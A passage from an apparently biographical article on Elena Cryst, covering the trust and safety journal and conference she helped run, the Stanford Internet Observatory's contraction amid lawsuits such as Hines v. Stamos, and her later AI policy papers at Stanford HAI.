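- Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt discussed Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had stopped serving the hate forum Kiwi Farms. The decision was Cloudflare's alone, he said, and doing nothing would also have hurt people.
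- The law professor evelyn douek said that every decision would involve some harm, so people needed to trust that companies had thought about it.

The second conference's agenda lists 26 sessions in 2023, up from 15 in 2022, not counting opening remarks, meals and posters. Cryst moderated eight short talks on policy proposals at the Trust and Safety Research Conference (2023), which had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. In 2024 she led a session in which instructors compared their trust and safety courses, and moderated talks on harmful AI-generated content. The draft agenda of the Trust & Safety Research Conference (2024) lists her affiliation as Stanford University, no longer SIO.

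These agendas show that she moderated and led sessions, but none lists her as an organizer. SIO had only 11 people at the end of 2022, so as deputy director she may well have helped plan the event.

The conference also had trouble reaching people outside rich countries. The call for the 2024 meeting, Stanford Internet Observatory's *3rd Annual Trust & Safety Research Conference announced for September 26-27, 2024*, offered speakers cheaper tickets but no money for travel, and a flight from Nairobi or Dhaka would cost far more than the ticket.

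### The journal and conference in 2026

Both projects continued after SIO stopped hosting them. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, which took over the Cyber Policy Center's work in September 2025, now publishes the journal and runs the conference. The journal's stated schedule is two issues a year plus occasional special issues, which is more realistic than four. It still acknowledges support from the Omidyar Network.

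The Journal of Online Trust and Safety published its fourteenth issue on September 30, 2026, with five commentaries and four research articles (Journal of Online Trust and Safety, 2026). One article traces the web hosts, content delivery networks and search engines that keep sites with nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images online and easy to find.

The fifth conference began the next day. When registration opened in June, the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2026* (2026) advertised an expected attendance of more than 500. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center plans another conference for fall 2027 and will announce the dates in the spring.

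## SIO's contraction in 2023 and 2024, and Cryst's move to Stanford HAI

The journal and the conference continued after the team that started them broke up. SIO's director left in November 2023 and its research manager left in June 2024, while a congressional committee was investigating SIO and conservative groups were suing it. Cryst's departure is much less well documented. She was still deputy director in late 2023, and by December 2024 she was co-writing policy papers at Stanford HAI.

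### The inquiries and lawsuits

Critics attacked SIO mainly over the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and sometimes reported them to platforms. They also objected to the Virality Project, a smaller effort that published briefings on rumors about COVID-19 vaccines.

*Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) traces the accusations to Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official. In late 2022 he began describing the EIP on his blog as a government-directed censorship plot. Several journalists then repeated the idea in connection with the "Twitter Files", a series of stories based on Twitter's internal documents. DiResta was among the accused, so she is not a neutral source on anyone's motives.

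Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, took up the accusation in Congress. His subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. Students had done much of the EIP's work, and according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, the requests also covered undergraduates and graduate students, whose names the committee published.

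Platformer counted three lawsuits against SIO and its researchers by June 2024. The two best documented both came before Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana. Missouri and Louisiana filed one of them, which became *Murthy v. Missouri*, in May 2022, mainly against the Biden administration. It named SIO at first, but the researchers were no longer defendants by the time the Supreme Court decided it, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, an NPR story from June 2024.

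The other case, *Hines v. Stamos*, began on May 2, 2023. America First Legal, which former Trump adviser Stephen Miller runs, filed it for Jill Hines, co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. In a press release about the case in December 2024, America First Legal listed these defendants:

- SIO, with Stamos and DiResta
- Kate Starbird of the University of Washington
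- Graphika
- the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab
- the Aspen Institute

Cryst is not on that list or on DiResta's, and neither Platformer nor NPR mentioned her in reporting on SIO's troubles. Her name may still appear in the complaint's exhibits or in the documents Congress collected, since the EIP's report names her among the leaders of SIO's team. But none of these accounts describes her as involved in the dispute, and her job title is not evidence that she was.

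### The departures and Stanford's account of them

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In early June 2024, DiResta left after Stanford did not renew her contract, and another employee's contract expired the same month. On June 13, Platformer, relying on unnamed sources, reported that others in the eight-person team had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. It described SIO as "winding down" and said the group would not research the 2024 election or any later one. Jeff Hancock would lead what remained, and the child safety work would continue at his Social Media Lab.

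Stanford disputed that it was dismantling SIO. A spokesperson said SIO's work "continues under new leadership" and listed child safety research, the journal, the conference and the teaching consortium. On June 18 the university added that SIO's founding grants were running out and that it was looking for new funding.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Platformer had also reported that the child safety work, the journal and the conference would survive, and Stanford's list did not include election research, which had drawn the attacks. "Dismantling" fairly describes what happened to the team, but it is less accurate for SIO's projects, several of which continued elsewhere at Stanford.

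The funding explanation is plausible for a five-year-old program that depended on grants, but the shortage of money was probably connected to the politics. NPR cited a *Washington Post* report that SIO had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate. Stamos, its main fundraiser, had already left, and Stanford was spending millions on lawyers. The university said the lawsuits and investigations chilled "freedom of inquiry", so it did not present money as the only problem.

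Both sides of the lawsuit now treat SIO as closed. America First Legal dates the closure to June 2024, and DiResta blames Stanford for shutting SIO down in response to lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She is grateful that the university paid for the legal defense but thinks it should also have answered the accusations in public. Stanford still described SIO as active in June 2024, so that date better fits the end of its election research than a formal closure. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center has since replaced SIO's parent, the Cyber Policy Center.

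### The critics' case and the researchers' reply

America First Legal accused the researchers of conspiring with the federal government "to target and censor conservative political speech" about COVID-19 and elections. In its complaint, it called their work "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". When Jordan heard of SIO's cuts, he posted "Free speech wins again!" and called SIO part of "the censorship regime".

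The legal argument depends on the alleged conspiracy with the government. The First Amendment limits how the government can restrict speech, but it doesn't stop Facebook from deleting a lawful post or a professor from asking it to. The critics therefore had to show that the researchers and platforms were acting on the government's behalf. Nicholas Barry, a lawyer at America First Legal, said private groups should not be able to "partner with the government to censor Americans' speech".

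Some facts behind this argument are undisputed. Students with federal internships came up with the idea for the EIP, election officials could send it reports, and its analysts sometimes recommended that platforms remove posts. Most false statements about elections are lawful. One can reasonably object to a university advising companies on which lawful posts to take down, even if no official ordered it.

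The researchers replied that they were private citizens doing research and that the platforms made their own decisions. DiResta points out that the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time, which matches the EIP's own figure of 65%. She adds that they mostly responded with labels, and that almost everything they removed was threats of violence, phishing or fake official accounts. Her claim about removals is harder to check because the EIP's published numbers don't break them down this way. She also says the EIP invited tips from both the Democratic and Republican national committees.

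Her reply is strongest on the scale of the alleged censorship. Benz claimed that the EIP had got 22 million tweets censored. According to DiResta, the number was a post-election count of all the tweets in the most viral rumors of 2020. It measured how far the rumors had spread. The EIP's tickets contained only a few thousand links.

### Murthy v. Missouri

In *Murthy*, two states and five social media users, including Hines and Hoft, argued that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress their speech. On July 4, 2023, Doughty ordered much of the federal government to limit its contact with social media companies. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit narrowed the order but agreed that officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms.

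The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 on June 26, 2024. It ruled on standing, a plaintiff's right to bring a case. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again.

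In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court found that none of the plaintiffs had shown this. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications at issue. Hines had the best evidence, but Facebook had acted against her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those contacts had also become much less frequent by 2022, when she sued. In Hoft's case, Twitter had cited its rule against posting intimate images without consent.

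The majority did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Goldman (2024) makes this point in *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* ("jawboning" means informal pressure by officials), although he is scathing about Doughty's original ruling. The justices accepted that the government had played a role in some moderation decisions. SIO was no longer a defendant, so the ruling did not clear or condemn its work. But it made the remaining case against the researchers much harder to win, because Hines and Hoft would now need evidence connecting a particular restriction to a particular defendant.

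### Hines v. Stamos

At a hearing on July 11, 2024, Fifth Circuit judges asked lawyers how to treat the Hines case after the Supreme Court had rejected similar claims by the same plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Censorship Case Faces 5th Circuit Standing Queries* (2024).

That December, Doughty refused to dismiss the case and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The defendants had argued that they had too little connection to Louisiana to be sued there. America First Legal announced a "VICTORY" and expected the documents to prove active censorship.

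Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, finding that Hines and Hoft lacked standing and that his court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. Hines's material appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope because it had nothing to do with elections. No document showed anyone at the EIP or the Virality Project reporting her posts to a platform, and Doughty wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar." Facebook's notice to Hines had cited its own policy on inauthentic behavior.

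Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, and in some of them the researchers had recommended that platforms remove posts. According to the judge's description, quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), platforms sometimes replied that they were reviewing the post or that it broke no rules, and sometimes that they had acted. In one case Facebook had labeled the post hours before the researchers reported it. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, but discovery found no communication with Twitter about him in the period before the suspension.

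Doughty first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have barred the plaintiffs from refiling it, and then changed the dismissal to one without prejudice. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who had spoken on Cryst's conference panel in 2022, worried that the case might return. The change was probably routine, since a court without jurisdiction normally can't give a final judgment on the merits.

Hines appealed, but Hoft did not. Hines's main evidence was timing. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee had sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. That submission and Facebook's moderation of her page were a day apart. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's November 24, 2026 ruling that Facebook had never removed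 or moderated the post, and that there was no sign the EIP had contacted Facebook about her. Hines's lawyers suggested that unsearched Slack or Zoom messages might contain something, but they had never asked for them. The three judges upheld the dismissal.

The episode gives some support to each side's view of the EIP. A political party used the channel to complain about a citizen's lawful lobbying, the kind of misuse critics feared, but the EIP's analyst looked at the complaint and rejected it.

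Doughty and the Fifth Circuit both accepted much of the censorship theory in *Murthy* before the Supreme Court reversed them, so DiResta's description of it as a fantasy that "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence" is too broad. But the record in *Hines* is strong evidence against the specific conspiracy America First Legal alleged. Its lawyers had three years and access to the defendants' files, and could not connect the researchers to the restrictions on either plaintiff.

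### Cryst at Stanford HAI

Stanford HAI does not give a start date for Cryst. The draft agenda for the September 2024 conference lists her only under Stanford University, and the earliest HAI paper with her name came out on December 4, 2024, so she probably joined that year. Platformer had reported that some of SIO's eight staff might find other jobs at the university, but it didn't name them. It is unclear whether she was one of them or why she moved.

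Her HAI page doesn't list her duties either. The institute's policy program publishes research for governments and teaches officials about AI, and the institute offers public servants a free online course with the learning platform Apolitical. Stanford HAI's *Staff* lists separate managers for policy research, policy programs and policy initiatives, along with a coordinator for policy and society. A director of policy and society presumably oversees some of this work, though the list doesn't show who reports to whom.

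Her publications are easier to trace. All of those on her HAI page are joint work, so she shares credit for their arguments with her co-authors.

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), the December 2024 brief that Cryst co-wrote with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, described a widening gap between universities and companies. It said that academic researchers had invented nearly all of AI's core technologies, but that no university could now build a frontier system, one comparable to industry's most capable. Companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power and were producing models 50 times larger. Cryst and her co-authors wanted governments to keep investing in public-sector AI, with universities leading the training of researchers and science in the public interest.

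The authors worked at a university institute that could benefit from such spending. Their figures show that universities could not compete on size, but size matters less for some kinds of research. Training researchers, which is one of universities' main jobs according to the brief, doesn't require a model as large as a company's.

In April 2025, Cryst and eight co-authors published *Mind the (Language) Gap*, a white paper on language models for "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for training. The paper called for more investment, development led by the communities concerned, and fair ownership of data. In July, she and four colleagues analyzed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which they described as favoring market-driven growth and light regulation, according to Stanford HAI.

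Governments use the phrase "AI sovereignty" to mean greater control over the AI their countries depend on, but they don't agree on what to control. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), by Juan Pava, Caroline Meinhardt, Cryst and James Landay, gives four reasons for the confusion. Earlier debates about "digital" and "data" sovereignty never settled on a definition. Governments usually mean national independence, while companies mean control over their own systems and data. The meaning also changes with which part of the technology is being discussed, from electricity and chips to data and models. Countries also have different goals, including security, economic growth, regulation and the protection of their culture.

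A data center in France that belongs to an American company and runs on American chips is under French jurisdiction but depends on foreign suppliers, so whether it counts as "sovereign" depends on the definition. Goals can also conflict. For example, a law that keeps data inside the country may help regulators but make international research harder.

Pava, Meinhardt, Cryst and Landay recommend that governments first state why they want to reduce a dependency and which part of the technology it involves. They argue that full self-sufficiency is too expensive for most countries, which should instead aim for "strategic interdependence", meaning they keep the ability to choose and change suppliers. These questions are useful, but politicians may not want to answer them. Pava and colleagues point out that vagueness has helped governments win support for very different policies under one name.

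A world model is an AI system that builds a representation of an environment and uses it to predict the effects of actions. A robot could use one to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup toward the edge of a table. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), which Cryst wrote with Daniel Zhang, Russell Wald, Fei-Fei Li and five others, sets out a policy agenda for these systems. Stanford Law School's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* summarizes the expected benefits, which include cheaper simulations for planning infrastructure, responding to crises and training robots.

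One problem is that, according to Stanford HAI's brief, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is safe enough for uses where a mistake could hurt people. Another is obtaining training data. Language models learned largely from text on the web, but world models need records that connect actions with their results, such as robot movements or vehicle fleet logs. Developers can't scrape these from the web, so the brief warns that a few organizations could end up controlling them. It recommends that federally funded research produce public datasets.

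The brief also treats world models as a national security matter, because cheaper autonomous systems could give a military advantage to countries or groups with fewer resources. This concern complicates the case for public data, since open records of robot behavior would help small laboratories compete with large companies but could also help the militaries and armed groups that the brief warns about.
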